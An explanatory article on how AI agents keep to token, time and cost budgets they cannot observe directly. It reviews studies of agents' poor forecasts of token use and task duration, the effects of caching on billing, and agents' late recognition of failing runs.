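# How AI agents keep to budgets, deadlines and cost limits they cannot observe

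## What does it mean for an agent to have a limit it cannot observe?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, calls a tool or writes output, reads the result and continues. A task may take a few steps or several hundred. Every step costs money and takes time, so users often attach a limit to the request, such as "spend at most five dollars on this" or "work on this for one hour".

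The model receives the five-dollar limit as part of the text of the request. In a basic set-up, it receives no running total and no clock. After fifty steps, its context still contains the limit but not the amount spent so far.

How serious this obstacle is depends on the resource. If the limit were ten web searches, the agent could count them in its own record. That record doesn't show how many dollars or minutes the agent has spent, and whether it could work them out depends on details of software, hardware and pricing that are mostly not in the conversation.

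### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it stores nothing between calls. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model can read at that step, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to open, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows this pattern, with added machinery for managing the context.

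Models read and write text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. Agents are expensive because the context keeps growing and the model reads all of it at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on 500 software problems, using a harness that carried the full history of prompts and replies into every later round. If an agent in such a harness opens a file at step 3, the model has read the file's text seventeen times by step 20, but the text appears in the context only once, with nothing to show that it was read repeatedly.

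The provider sends the harness a usage record with each reply, and the harness can count tool calls and check the time. But the model gets this information only if the harness passes it on.

### Budget, use and remainder

An agent's remaining budget is the total budget minus what it has used so far. When a user states a limit, the agent learns the total, but the total isn't much help during the work unless the agent also knows, or has a decent estimate of, how much it has used.

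The amount an agent has used so far, C, is *observable* at a given step if what the agent has received by then is enough to work it out. C is not observable if the agent could have received exactly the same text in another run that used a different amount. Observability depends on the information the agent has, so an agent can still miscount ten tool calls that are all visible in its context, or guess an unobservable dollar figure correctly. An agent that cannot determine C exactly may still be able to work out a minimum. C can also become observable partway through a run if the agent calls a tool that returns a reading.

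Without C, an agent can only act on a plan. Suppose it has five dollars and plans ten searches, expecting each to cost 40 cents. If each search actually costs 60 cents, the ten searches will cost six dollars, and nothing in the context changes when the total passes five. If the agent gets a reading after the fourth search ($2.40 spent, $2.60 left), it can work out that only four more searches fit and stop at $4.80. Control engineers call acting on the plan alone open-loop control, and adjusting it in response to readings closed-loop control. An open-loop agent can still keep to its budget, but only if its forecast was good or it left a generous margin, and repeated runs of the same task vary a good deal in what they use.

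Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agents need the closed-loop kind. An operating system gives an ordinary program a fixed amount of memory and kills it if it asks for too much, so the program need not reason about the limit. An agent with a budget might reasonably spend more on a valuable goal, or simplify its approach as the money runs down. Foster points out that such graceful degradation requires the agent to monitor its own consumption. In his example of an agent that doesn't, the agent finds an anomaly in a cloud deployment and starts paid resources to deal with it, and the cost surfaces only after the budget has gone. The paper's argument is conceptual and this scenario is an illustration, not a measurement, but one can check for each resource whether an agent is able to monitor its consumption.

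### What an agent can work out about its own use

Tool calls are easy to track because each call and its result appear in the context, so the agent can find C by counting. This works only while the record is complete. Harnesses for long tasks often replace earlier steps with a summary, and if the summary omits the number of calls, the agent loses that information. The agent also can't count the calls made by a second agent it has given part of the work to, if it receives only the answer.

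Elapsed time is much harder. For the time a model spends writing, the relation is simple:

elapsed generation time = output tokens / generation speed

An agent can estimate how many tokens it has written, but it cannot observe how fast they were generated. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which take 4 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, 8 seconds through a provider's interface with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. These times correspond to 50, 25 and 10 tokens per second. An agent that assumed 50 tokens per second would write 180,000 tokens to fill one hour, which would take five hours on the consumer card. Training can't give the agent a speed that stays correct, because speed depends on the hardware in use and on how many requests the provider processes together, and some providers sell the same model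 in several speed modes.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They propose that models treat tokens as units of time, with duration equal to the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. In one experiment, they showed six models pairs of conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases, and in 93% to 100% when the prompt included the token counts. But the prompt also stated that one model had generated everything at a constant speed. At a constant speed, the longer text always takes longer, so the models could rank the durations without knowing the speed. An agent told to "work for one hour" has to estimate a duration in minutes, which does depend on the speed.

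Generating text takes up only part of the hour. A test suite may run for two seconds or twenty minutes, and the context shows its output without necessarily showing how long it took. The agent also can't infer how long it waited for a person from the length of their input. Wang and colleagues note that a user may think for a long time and type a few words, or paste a long passage in a moment. Calculating elapsed time takes two timestamps, so one at the start of the context does not help much on its own. An agent with command-line access can usually get a later one from the system clock, but it has to check.

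An agent that judges its total token use by the length of its visible context will undercount, because the model reads the whole context again on every turn. Suppose an agent's first context has 2,000 tokens and each of 19 later turns adds 3,000, counting both its own output and the tool results. The last context holds 2,000 + 19 × 3,000 = 59,000 tokens. But the model has read twenty contexts, of 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and so on up to 59,000 tokens, which add up to 20 × (2,000 + 59,000) / 2 = 610,000. An estimate based on the last context alone would miss about nine tenths of the tokens read.

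The number of steps matters as much as the amount of text. If the same 57,000 added tokens had arrived in three large turns instead of nineteen small ones, the model would have read 122,000 tokens over four calls, a fifth as many. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) reports a similar effect in coding agents. Agents that could act through Python used fewer tokens than agents restricted to shell commands, mainly because they needed fewer steps, not because each step used fewer tokens. In ordinary use, re-reading takes far more tokens than everything else. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

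An agent could in principle do the sum above. The steps are in its context, it can estimate their lengths, and it may have learned that harnesses re-send the history. It can therefore partly infer its billed tokens (all tokens charged over the run, with re-read context counted each time). The estimate fails for tokens that are missing from its context: earlier reasoning that the harness drops between turns, text that a summary has replaced, and the harness's own calls to other models.

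Money adds prices to all this, and there are several. For the models that Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, tested, the charge for a run is

C = p_in × (U + 1.25 W + 0.1 R) + p_out × O

where p_in and p_out are the prices of an input and an output token, and O is the number of output tokens. The rest concerns caching. A provider can store the processed form of a context and reuse it when the same text comes round again, which is cheaper than processing it afresh. R counts tokens read from that store at a tenth of the input price, W counts tokens written to it at a surcharge of a quarter, and U counts input tokens that bypass it.

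The twenty calls in the earlier example used 610,000 tokens, of which 59,000 were new when the model first read them and 551,000 were repeats. If repeats cost a tenth as much as new tokens, the charge equals that for 114,100 new tokens, leaving aside output prices and the fee for writing to the cache. But the rate varies. Anthropic (2026) launched its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September at $10 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million cache reads, which is a fortieth. At a $10 input price, the twenty calls would cost $6.10 with no caching, $1.14 with cache reads at a tenth and $0.73 at a fortieth. The agent's context could be identical in all three cases, but only the uncached calls would exceed a five-dollar limit. An agent therefore cannot observe its spending from its context alone, even if it counts its tokens perfectly.

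People outside the provider may not be able to do the full calculation. Weinberger and Hozez had the provider's usage records and published prices, and their formula reproduced the cost of the typical run to within about 1%. But it left 8.7% of the total spending across all runs unexplained, apparently because the usage field for output includes hidden reasoning on one model and excludes it on another. An agent in a plain set-up has no usage records and no reliable access to the prices.

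The same study is the source of a figure now used to warn against equating tokens with cost. Agarwal and colleagues cite it as showing that removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to diagnose problems and reread what had been removed. Weinberger and Hozez ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 103 tasks, 712 times unmodified and 712 times with a tool that compressed command output before the model read it, and compared what the provider charged. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 2.8% to 11.3%, so it is fairly certain that compression raised the cost.

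The explanation is less certain. Tool output made up only about 3.3% of cost in their benchmark sessions, so cutting it by 38.4% could save at most about 1.3% of the bill. The system prompt and tool definitions, which go out with every call, made up roughly 75%. Runs with the compressor also took slightly more turns (4.69 on average against 4.46), and each extra turn sends everything again. Weinberger and Hozez say only that these patterns are consistent with a possible mechanism. They also report that 87 of the 100 tasks they examined with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost no reduction, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to compression itself. Both work for PointFive, and in the company's web summary of the paper, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) disclose that the compressor was PointFive's own experimental build. The research is therefore not independent, but the result is easier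 to believe because it makes the company's own tool look bad. The case does show that an agent, or its owner, could watch one token count fall by more than a third while the bill went up.

| Resource | In the context | What the agent could infer | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Every call and result | The exact count, while the record is complete | Calls lost in a summary or made by other agents |
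| Tokens | The current text and the sequence of steps | A rough total, if it allows for re-reading | Dropped reasoning, replaced text, the harness's own calls to models |
| Wall-clock time | Its own output; timestamps, if the harness adds them | An interval between two timestamps; which of two texts took longer at equal speed | Generation speed, load on the hardware, network delay, tool and waiting time |
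| Money | Usually nothing beyond the text itself | A wide range, from a token estimate and remembered prices | Current prices, discounts, what came from the cache |

### Four abilities

To keep to a budget, an agent has to *track* C, which means knowing its current value accurately. It also has to *forecast* what the task will consume, either beforehand or during the work. It uses both to *judge feasibility*, which means deciding whether B − C is enough for the work that is left. It then has to *change its behaviour* accordingly, for instance by skipping an optional check, switching to a tool that uses less of the budget, handing over what is ready or asking the user for a larger budget.

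An agent can succeed at one of three tasks and fail at another: tracking its spending, estimating the cost of the remaining work, and acting on that estimate. A meter that reads "$2.60 left" handles the tracking, but the agent still doesn't know whether fixing the remaining bug will cost one dollar or ten. A second agent may correctly judge that the money will run out before it finishes, and carry on anyway. A third may see a low reading and wrap up, even though it could have finished within the budget. To an observer, the second agent seems to ignore its budget and the third seems to respect it, although only the second estimated the cost correctly.

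Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature that gives some Claude models a token budget and a countdown. It warns that if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours, the model may respond by declining the task, cutting its scope aggressively or stopping early with a partial result. This is sensible if the model has correctly judged what it can do within the budget. Anthropic advises developers who meet unexpected refusals to raise the budget before they look for other causes.

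### Stated limit, meter and cap

"The agent has a limit" can describe several arrangements. A *stated limit* is a budget that appears in the agent's context, whether or not anything enforces it. A *meter* is a reading of C or B − C that the agent receives in its context or through a tool. A *cap* is a budget that the harness or provider enforces by ending or blocking the run, whether or not the context mentions it. Each can exist without the others. The request to spend at most five dollars is only a stated limit, and a harness that stamps the time on every tool result provides a meter without a limit.

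Anthropic's task budgets combine a stated limit with a meter but have no cap. The model sees how many tokens remain and can exceed the limit, which the documentation calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting puts a hard limit on the output of each request. The countdown can also differ from the bill, because it counts new text once and ignores re-sent history. In Anthropic's three-turn example, the client sends about 20,820 tokens and the countdown falls by 19,000. The gap is small because the run is short. In the twenty-call run above, the same rule would count about 57,000 tokens plus the final answer, while the model reads 610,000 across all the calls. An agent could therefore stay within its budget and still run up a larger bill than the person paying expected.

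*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to spending caps on Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, describes the opposite arrangement. Its example agent has instructions to research a market until it is confident that its report is complete, with no mention of money. The platform caps spending at $0.10, but it checks the total only between requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. The run therefore pauses at $0.12, after eleven tool calls and before the agent has written any message. Avilla raises the cap to $5, and the agent resumes where it stopped and finishes the report at $1.83. The platform kept spending to within one request of the cap without any help from the agent, which had no reason to save its findings before reaching a cap that wasn't in its instructions.

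An experiment that gives one group of agents both a budget figure and a countdown, and another group neither, cannot show which of the two caused a difference in results. If a cap also cuts off agents that overspend, the first group will seem to control its spending even if none of its agents changed their behavior.

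## Can an agent predict what a task will cost before it starts?

An agent that cannot see how much it has used has to rely on its forecast, and the agents researchers have tested forecast poorly. They underestimate how many tokens they will use on long coding tasks, and most overestimate how much time they will take in tests of time estimation. The evidence comes mainly from one study of tokens and one of time, which used different tasks and had only one model, GPT-5, in common.

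### Forecasting tokens

To test token forecasts, Bai and colleagues first measured how many tokens the tasks actually used. Their 500 software problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real GitHub issues with tests that check each fix. They ran every problem four times in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

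The researchers then gave the same agents the same problems, but told each agent to estimate how many tokens it would use to solve the problem, without starting on a fix. The agent could search the code, read files and run the existing tests. It then had to submit figures for input, output and total tokens, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a breakdown by phase (reading, debugging, verification and so on). Each model made three forecasts per problem. This is a fairly generous test, since the agents could look over the job much as a developer would before quoting a price.

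Even so, the forecasts matched actual use only loosely. The best correlation was 0.39 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. If token counts followed a bell curve, a forecaster with that correlation would correctly pick which of two problems would use more tokens about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Real token counts have a long upper tail, so the 63% is only a rough guide.

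A correlation shows whether forecasts rise and fall with actual use, but not whether they are the right size. An agent that always forecast half of what it used would have a perfect correlation of 1. For all eight models, most forecasts were too low. The shortfall was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed in a narrow range even for problems that used millions.

The worked example in Bai and colleagues' prompt seems to have improved the forecasts of at least two models. The example paired an invented bug with a forecast of 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. This could have pulled the models' forecasts down, since *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) puts the average for a SWE-bench Verified task at around 4 million tokens. When Bai and colleagues removed the example, most models failed to follow the instruction to estimate at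 all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still complied, but their underestimates got worse and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Input was harder to predict than output for every model except Kimi K2, probably because a model re-reads its context on every call. If the earlier run of twenty calls and 610,000 input tokens turned out to need forty calls, its output would roughly double, but its input would roughly quadruple to 2.42 million tokens. Input also depends on when text enters the context. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that a text of g tokens adds n × g input tokens if it enters with n calls to go, so a 5,000-token file opened with thirty calls to go adds 150,000. Before starting, the agent doesn't know how many calls it will make or which files it will open early.

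Human judgement of the problems does not help much either. SWE-bench Verified includes expert estimates of how long a developer would need for each fix. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with token use and found a Kendall correlation of 0.32, a measure based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Of the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour, while 11.1% of the over-an-hour problems used fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute problem.

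Cost is hard to predict partly because it depends on the agent's habits as well as the problem. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems, and large differences between models remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved. To predict its costs well, an agent would need to know how it tends to work, such as how often it reopens files it has already read.

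### Forecasting time

Garikaparthi tested models' time forecasts on 68 tasks, including summaries, puzzles, stories, and programs ranging from "hello world" to a regular-expression engine. Garikaparthi asked each model how many seconds a task would take it, then had it do the task and timed the reply. In most of the study, the model wrote a single response without tools. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran through OpenAI's interface, and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, ran on local hardware.

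| Model | Median forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation | Hard pairs ordered correctly (of 26) | Counter-intuitive pairs among them (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 | 15 | 6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 14 | 5 |

The paper's headline finding of overestimation applies only to the two OpenAI models. The open models guessed too low at the median, and their correlations were not statistically distinguishable from zero. OLMo3-7B guessed too high on easy tasks and far too low on very hard ones, the pattern you would expect if its estimates hardly changed with the task.

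GPT-5's correlation of 0.55 suggests that it can tell a long job from a short one to some extent, but it gets the scale wrong. Garikaparthi varied how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and the median forecast went from 7.8 times too long at minimal effort to 3.8 times too long at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes this to slower answers rather than better forecasting, because the extra reasoning took time and brought the actual duration closer to the estimate. Qwen3-8B also failed to account for its extra reasoning, but its forecasts were already too short, so they became less accurate. Its optional thinking mode produced three to five times as many output tokens, and its median forecast dropped from 78% of the actual time to 59%.

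A model that gets the scale of durations wrong might still know which of two tasks will take longer. On randomly chosen pairs, the models were nearly always right, since the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi also put together 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task labelled more difficult finishes sooner. GPT-5 got 2 of those 11 right, which Garikaparthi takes as proof that it judges duration by apparent difficulty.

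That may be true, but eleven pairs are weak evidence. Random guessing would score this low or lower about 3% of the time, and with four models guessing, the chance that at least one would do so is about 12%. The other three models scored 5 or 6. Some pairs are also nearly tied (8.3 seconds against 8.4, for instance). And because Garikaparthi chose these pairs so that difficulty would mislead, the result doesn't show how often difficulty misleads in ordinary work, though the near-perfect score on random pairs suggests that it usually doesn't.

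After the model finished each task, Garikaparthi also asked it how long the task had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. The context contained no times for the models to recall, so these answers were estimates made with the finished text in view. OLMo3-7B came close, estimating 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 27, but Garikaparthi calls this a likely coincidence because its estimates didn't track duration across tasks.

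Only the last experiment involved agents in the sense used here. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each attempted six jobs, such as building a landing page or debugging a multi-file project, using a command line, Python and a text editor. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds. It had overestimated the time by a factor of 6 to 9.5 on five jobs and by a factor of 26 on the sixth, a test suite.

The paper's summary, that agents were off by 5 to 10 times, fits GPT-5 reasonably well but not GPT-4o. GPT-4o completed only two of its six tasks. It overestimated the length of its two short runs by factors of 11 and 15, and underestimated three of the other four. Those four all lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute limit cut them off. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that each had taken half a minute or less. Six tasks per model are too few to establish a typical error, but they show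 that time forecasts can also be too short when an agent gets stuck.

None of these models is current, but *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that three leading agents of 2026 still mostly overestimated how long tasks would take. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

An agent can underestimate the tokens a task will use and still overestimate how long it will take, because a time forecast depends on both the amount of work and the pace. Suppose an agent expects to write 5,000 tokens and actually writes 10,000. If it also assumes a pace of 5 tokens per second when the true pace is 50, it will forecast 1,000 seconds for a job that takes 200. Re-read context widens the gap, because models process input much faster than they write output. Leaving a million input tokens out of the forecast can make the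 token estimate far too low, even though processing them adds little to the running time.

This is a reconstruction, since neither Bai and colleagues nor Garikaparthi collected both forecasts for the same runs. Their tasks also differed. Garikaparthi's were mostly single answers that took seconds and had little room to run long, while Bai and colleagues gave their agents whole code repositories.

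The usual explanation for why models overestimate time is that they learn durations from text that people wrote about people. A web page that calls something a twenty-minute job means twenty minutes for a person. GPT-5's estimates for jobs of about a minute do look like human durations. The published ratios imply that it forecast between 4 and 10 minutes for five of its six agentic tasks. In a preliminary study, however, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked two newer models how long a skilled professional would need, and the answers were three to four times longer than the models' forecasts for themselves, so those models did not simply repeat a human duration. They may start from a human duration and shorten it too little, but that is conjecture, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko stress that their experiments do not settle where the estimates come from. Human durations also do not explain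 why the two small open models guessed too low.

The agents may have underestimated input tokens because they didn't allow for re-reading context, though this can't explain why they also underestimated output tokens. It would fit with the shortfall being largest for input. It would also fit with input forecasts falling further short without the worked example, which had allowed for re-reading by budgeting 450,000 input tokens for a reading phase whose listed files total about 130,000.

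Agents may also plan for a run in which everything works. Bai and colleagues found that in the more expensive runs of a problem, agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Most models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of the eight could solve than on the 230 that all of them solved, with Kimi K2 using about 2 million more. An agent that doesn't foresee failed attempts will underestimate both input and output, and input by more, because of the multiplication described above. This explains more of the evidence than neglected re-reading does, but it is also conjecture. It could be tested by comparing the agents' forecasts for each phase with the tokens each phase used. Bai and colleagues collected those breakdowns, but their published comparison uses the totals.

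### How much of the error is chance?

Even an agent that understood itself better would make some prediction errors, because its token use can vary widely between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found differences of up to 30 times between runs of one problem, though on average the highest-usage run of four used about twice as many tokens as the lowest.

Trivedi and Schmitt, who work at the code-analysis company SonarSource, found something similar with a newer model. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 programming tasks, ten times on each of two versions of the code. Within a group of ten runs with the same prompt and code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, and it was more than double the lowest in roughly 72% of groups. In the most extreme group, the counts ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million.

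Even an agent that knows the exact odds can't always predict what a task will cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $2.00, $2.50, $3.20 or $4.00, and the agent knows this. Its best single forecast is in the middle, at $2.85, which will still miss by about 68 cents on average. An agent that always forecasts $1.00 will miss by about $1.93 on average. No forecaster could avoid the first 68 cents of that error, which is due to chance, but the remaining $1.25 is due to the agent's ignorance.

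If the budget is three dollars and half the runs will cost more than that, a well-informed agent cannot truthfully say yes or no when asked whether the task will fit. A useful answer would be a range of costs, or the probability that the task will stay within the budget.

Chance is unlikely to be the main reason Bai and colleagues found weak correlations. They averaged each problem's token use over four runs, which evens out some of the random variation. These averages differed between problems by as much as 7 million tokens, so a good forecaster would have had large differences to predict.

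Some of what the agents didn't know may, however, be impossible to know before the work begins. Ouyang and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on records of earlier runs and compared it with the agents' own forecasts. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the agent's forecast before the start missed by 152,000 tokens on average and the trained predictor's by 144,000. Both errors are large, since the median run used 245,000 to 315,000 tokens, depending on the harness. The trained predictor was clearly more accurate only once it could revise its forecast during the run. Better forecasts before the start may still be possible, since each version of the predictor learned from only about 58 of the 144 software problems.

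The agents did considerably worse than the predictor at estimating ranges. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for a low and a high figure that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The ranges the agents gave before starting a task contained it only 52.7% of the time. The trained predictor's ranges were about twice as wide and contained it 82.0% of the time, still short of 90%. The agents' error here plainly comes from a lack of information, because past records can reveal how much runs vary even when the result of the next run is unpredictable. Ranges this unreliable give an agent's owner false confidence, especially if the owner uses them to set a budget.

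### Using a rough forecast

A forecast with a correlation of 0.39 can help sort tasks, though it is too imprecise for quoting a price. If an agent has a hundred tasks waiting, those with the highest forecasts are more likely than the rest to be expensive, and a person could review them before the agent starts. Bai and colleagues suggest using forecasts this way, to give early warnings, ask for explicit approval of tasks that look costly, or choose a cheaper way of running them. The models in Garikaparthi's study also did well at coarse comparisons, putting nearly every random pair in the right order.

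If an agent's logged usage is typically three times its forecast, the owner can correct for this bias by multiplying new forecasts by three, although they will still rank tasks just as poorly. Telling the model about its bias is less dependable. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far it had overestimated one task, its average overestimate went from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. But the second figure comes from five different tasks, so the two are not comparable, and individual forecasts were still off by two to four times. Garikaparthi recommends that developers log how long each type of task takes and look the figure up.

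The forecast also uses tokens if the agent inspects the code first. For GPT-5.2, the inspection cost less than 6% as much as the task, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task. Spending more on the forecast didn't reliably make it more accurate.

Someone who sets a cap from a forecast has to decide how much of the forecast range to cover. In the four-dollar example above, a cap of $4.00 lets every run finish and a cap of $3.20 stops one in four. Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four runs by cost and found that, on average, success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, with accuracy peaking at intermediate cost. This seems to favour the tighter cap, but it doesn't show that the extra spending in the most expensive runs was useless, because an agent that runs into difficulty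 both spends more and fails more often. Some of the expensive runs did solve their problem, and a tight cap would have stopped them before they did.

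## Can an agent tell midway how much more it will need?

Midway through a task, an agent has information it lacked at the start, such as how large the files are, how many tokens each step takes and whether its first idea worked. It could use this to revise its forecast, and stop early if the task no longer fits the budget.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether five models could estimate midway through a task how much more they would need. The models usually guessed too low, and on runs that ended in failure they tended to detect the failure late. They made both errors even though the researchers showed them at every step how much they had used.

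### How the test works

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of budget. An *internal* budget limits the agent's computation, which they measure in tokens. An *external* budget limits the resources its actions commit in the world, such as money, time or stock. An agent that manages a warehouse might use a few hundred tokens to order $50,000 worth of goods. External budgets can also interact, because extra stock may raise sales but takes up storage space.

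The test has two passes. In the first, an agent does a task without a budget while the researchers log every turn and its resource use. In the second, they show the same model the log through the first turn, along with the budget and a summary of use so far. The model must estimate a range for how much more it will need, or answer "impossible" if it can no longer finish within the budget. The researchers repeat this for every later turn except the last, when nothing remains to predict. They call the method progressive interval estimation.

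Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended, and a budget of 1,400 tokens. The first search uses 420 tokens, the second 390 and the final answer 180. After the first search, the model estimates that it needs another 450 to 700 tokens, and it actually needs 570. After the second, it estimates 120 to 250 and needs 180.

The researchers used replay because asking for estimates during live work would add tokens to the task's own total. The drawback is that the model's answer doesn't affect the run, so the test can't show whether an agent would think of checking its budget during real work, or would change course after a bad estimate.

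### How the answers are scored

Lin and colleagues score three things. The first, *feasibility prediction*, is whether the model correctly predicts, at each point, if the run will succeed within the budget. It is scored by macro-F1, which averages the model's performance on runs that succeed and runs that fail, so a model that always answers "feasible" gets only 33.3% when half the runs succeed. The second, *failure detection*, covers only the "impossible" answers. It combines the share of those answers that were right with the share of failing cases that the model labelled "impossible".

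The third measure applies to runs that succeed, and scores the range itself. If R is the amount the agent really went on to use, then

score = coverage × tightness

Coverage is 1 if the range contains R and 0 if it doesn't. Tightness is 1 − (high − low) / R, with a minimum of 0. Suppose R is 1,000 tokens:

- [800, 1,200] contains R and is 400 wide, so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- [500, 1,500] contains R but is 1,000 wide, so it scores 0.
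- [200, 900] is narrow enough to earn something, but it misses R and scores 0.

An answer of "impossible" on a run that succeeds also scores 0. Because tightness is relative to R, a range must be narrower to earn the same score as the work nears its end. In the *Hobbit* example, the first range scores 0.56 and the second only 0.28, although the second is about half as wide.

This score can reward a model for giving a narrower range than its uncertainty warrants. Suppose a model correctly estimates that the remainder is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens. The full range always contains the true value but scores 0. The range with the best expected score is roughly 960 to 1,500, which contains the true value only 54% of the time. The prompts also set no confidence level, and the models were told only to make the range as tight as possible while still covering the true value.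 A model whose ranges contain the true value less than half the time is therefore not necessarily overconfident.

### The tasks and models

Three of the four tasks have token budgets. In Sokoban, which has a budget of 2,500 tokens, the agent solves a puzzle by pushing boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In Search-R1, which has a budget of 3,500 tokens, the agent answers questions that may take several searches. The third is SWE-bench, the set of real software problems described earlier, where runs could last up to 160 turns.

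The fourth task, Warehouse, has external budgets. The agent runs a consumer-electronics supplier for about five months of simulated time, using demand data from a real US distributor. It must reach a target amount of cash within limits on total cost, time and storage (measured as items held multiplied by weeks).

The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each did 128 runs per task, or 64 on SWE-bench. Lin and colleagues set the models to reason little or not at all and limited responses to 800 tokens, so the results may understate what they could do with more reasoning.

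The puzzle and search budgets are also far smaller than the hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens that coding agents use. On Search-R1, three of the models needed only about two turns on average, which leaves little room to test predictions made midway.

### Good workers, poor estimators

Across twenty combinations of model and task, the predicted ranges contained the true remainder between 0% and 50% of the time, with a median of about 23%. The models that were best at the tasks were often not the best at estimating. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly (75.8%, against 71.1% for Sonnet), but Sonnet's ranges contained the true remainder more often (36.5%, against 23.1% for Opus). On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most problems, Gemini was best at predicting feasibility, and GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate ranges.

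Lin and colleagues summarise this as a weak correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness. They apply that figure to range accuracy in one place and to feasibility prediction in another, and Warehouse has no success rate. For the other three tasks, their published results give a correlation of 0.44 between success and range accuracy. Without Qwen3-235B, which was weak at both, the correlation falls to about zero, so among the four stronger models, task success is almost unrelated to how well a model estimates what it has left to do.

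### Too optimistic, and late to see failure

In all twenty combinations, the models underestimated the remainder more often than they overestimated it. In a later version of the paper, Lin and colleagues report that this was true at every stage of the run in seventeen of the twenty.

Agents' forecasts before the start may have been low because they overlooked that a model re-reads its context at every step. That can't explain the optimism here, because Lin and colleagues counted each token only once, when it was new. The other explanation, that agents plan for a run in which everything works, fits better. The tokens remaining in a failing run include those used on work that leads nowhere, so a model could correctly estimate the tokens needed to finish successfully and still guess too low.

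On runs that eventually failed, the models still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save. Gemini on Sokoban was a clear exception, with a failure-detection score of 79.9%, while the other four models scored between 16% and 34%. Seeing more of a run didn't reliably help. When Lin and colleagues counted estimates from all turns instead of only the first, Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban rose by 21.9 points, but Qwen's on SWE-bench fell by 12.5.

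Hindsight may make late recognition look worse than it was. Suppose ten runs have reached the same point and three of them will succeed. Even an agent that knows this can't answer "30% likely" in this test, and "impossible" would be wrong for three of the runs. If it answers "feasible" for all ten, the results will show seven unrecognised failures, even though nobody could have known which runs would fail.

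Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that agents' confidence halfway through a task only weakly predicted whether they would succeed. They had five open-weight models research difficult questions on the web and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. When they compared a successful run with a failed one, the agent's confidence at the halfway point was higher on the successful run in at most 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At the end, the figure was 85%.

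Li and colleagues attribute this to how often agents change direction. On BrowseComp, the search task where they did so most often, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5. When an agent was confident at the halfway point, it was often confident in a line of search that it later dropped. On command-line tasks, where early actions leave lasting changes and agents switch approach less often, three models ordered 66% to 78% of pairs correctly at the halfway point.

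The agents were overconfident as well as uncertain. Halfway through the web research, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't fully explain this gap, because an agent that can't tell which runs will fail could still know that most of them will.

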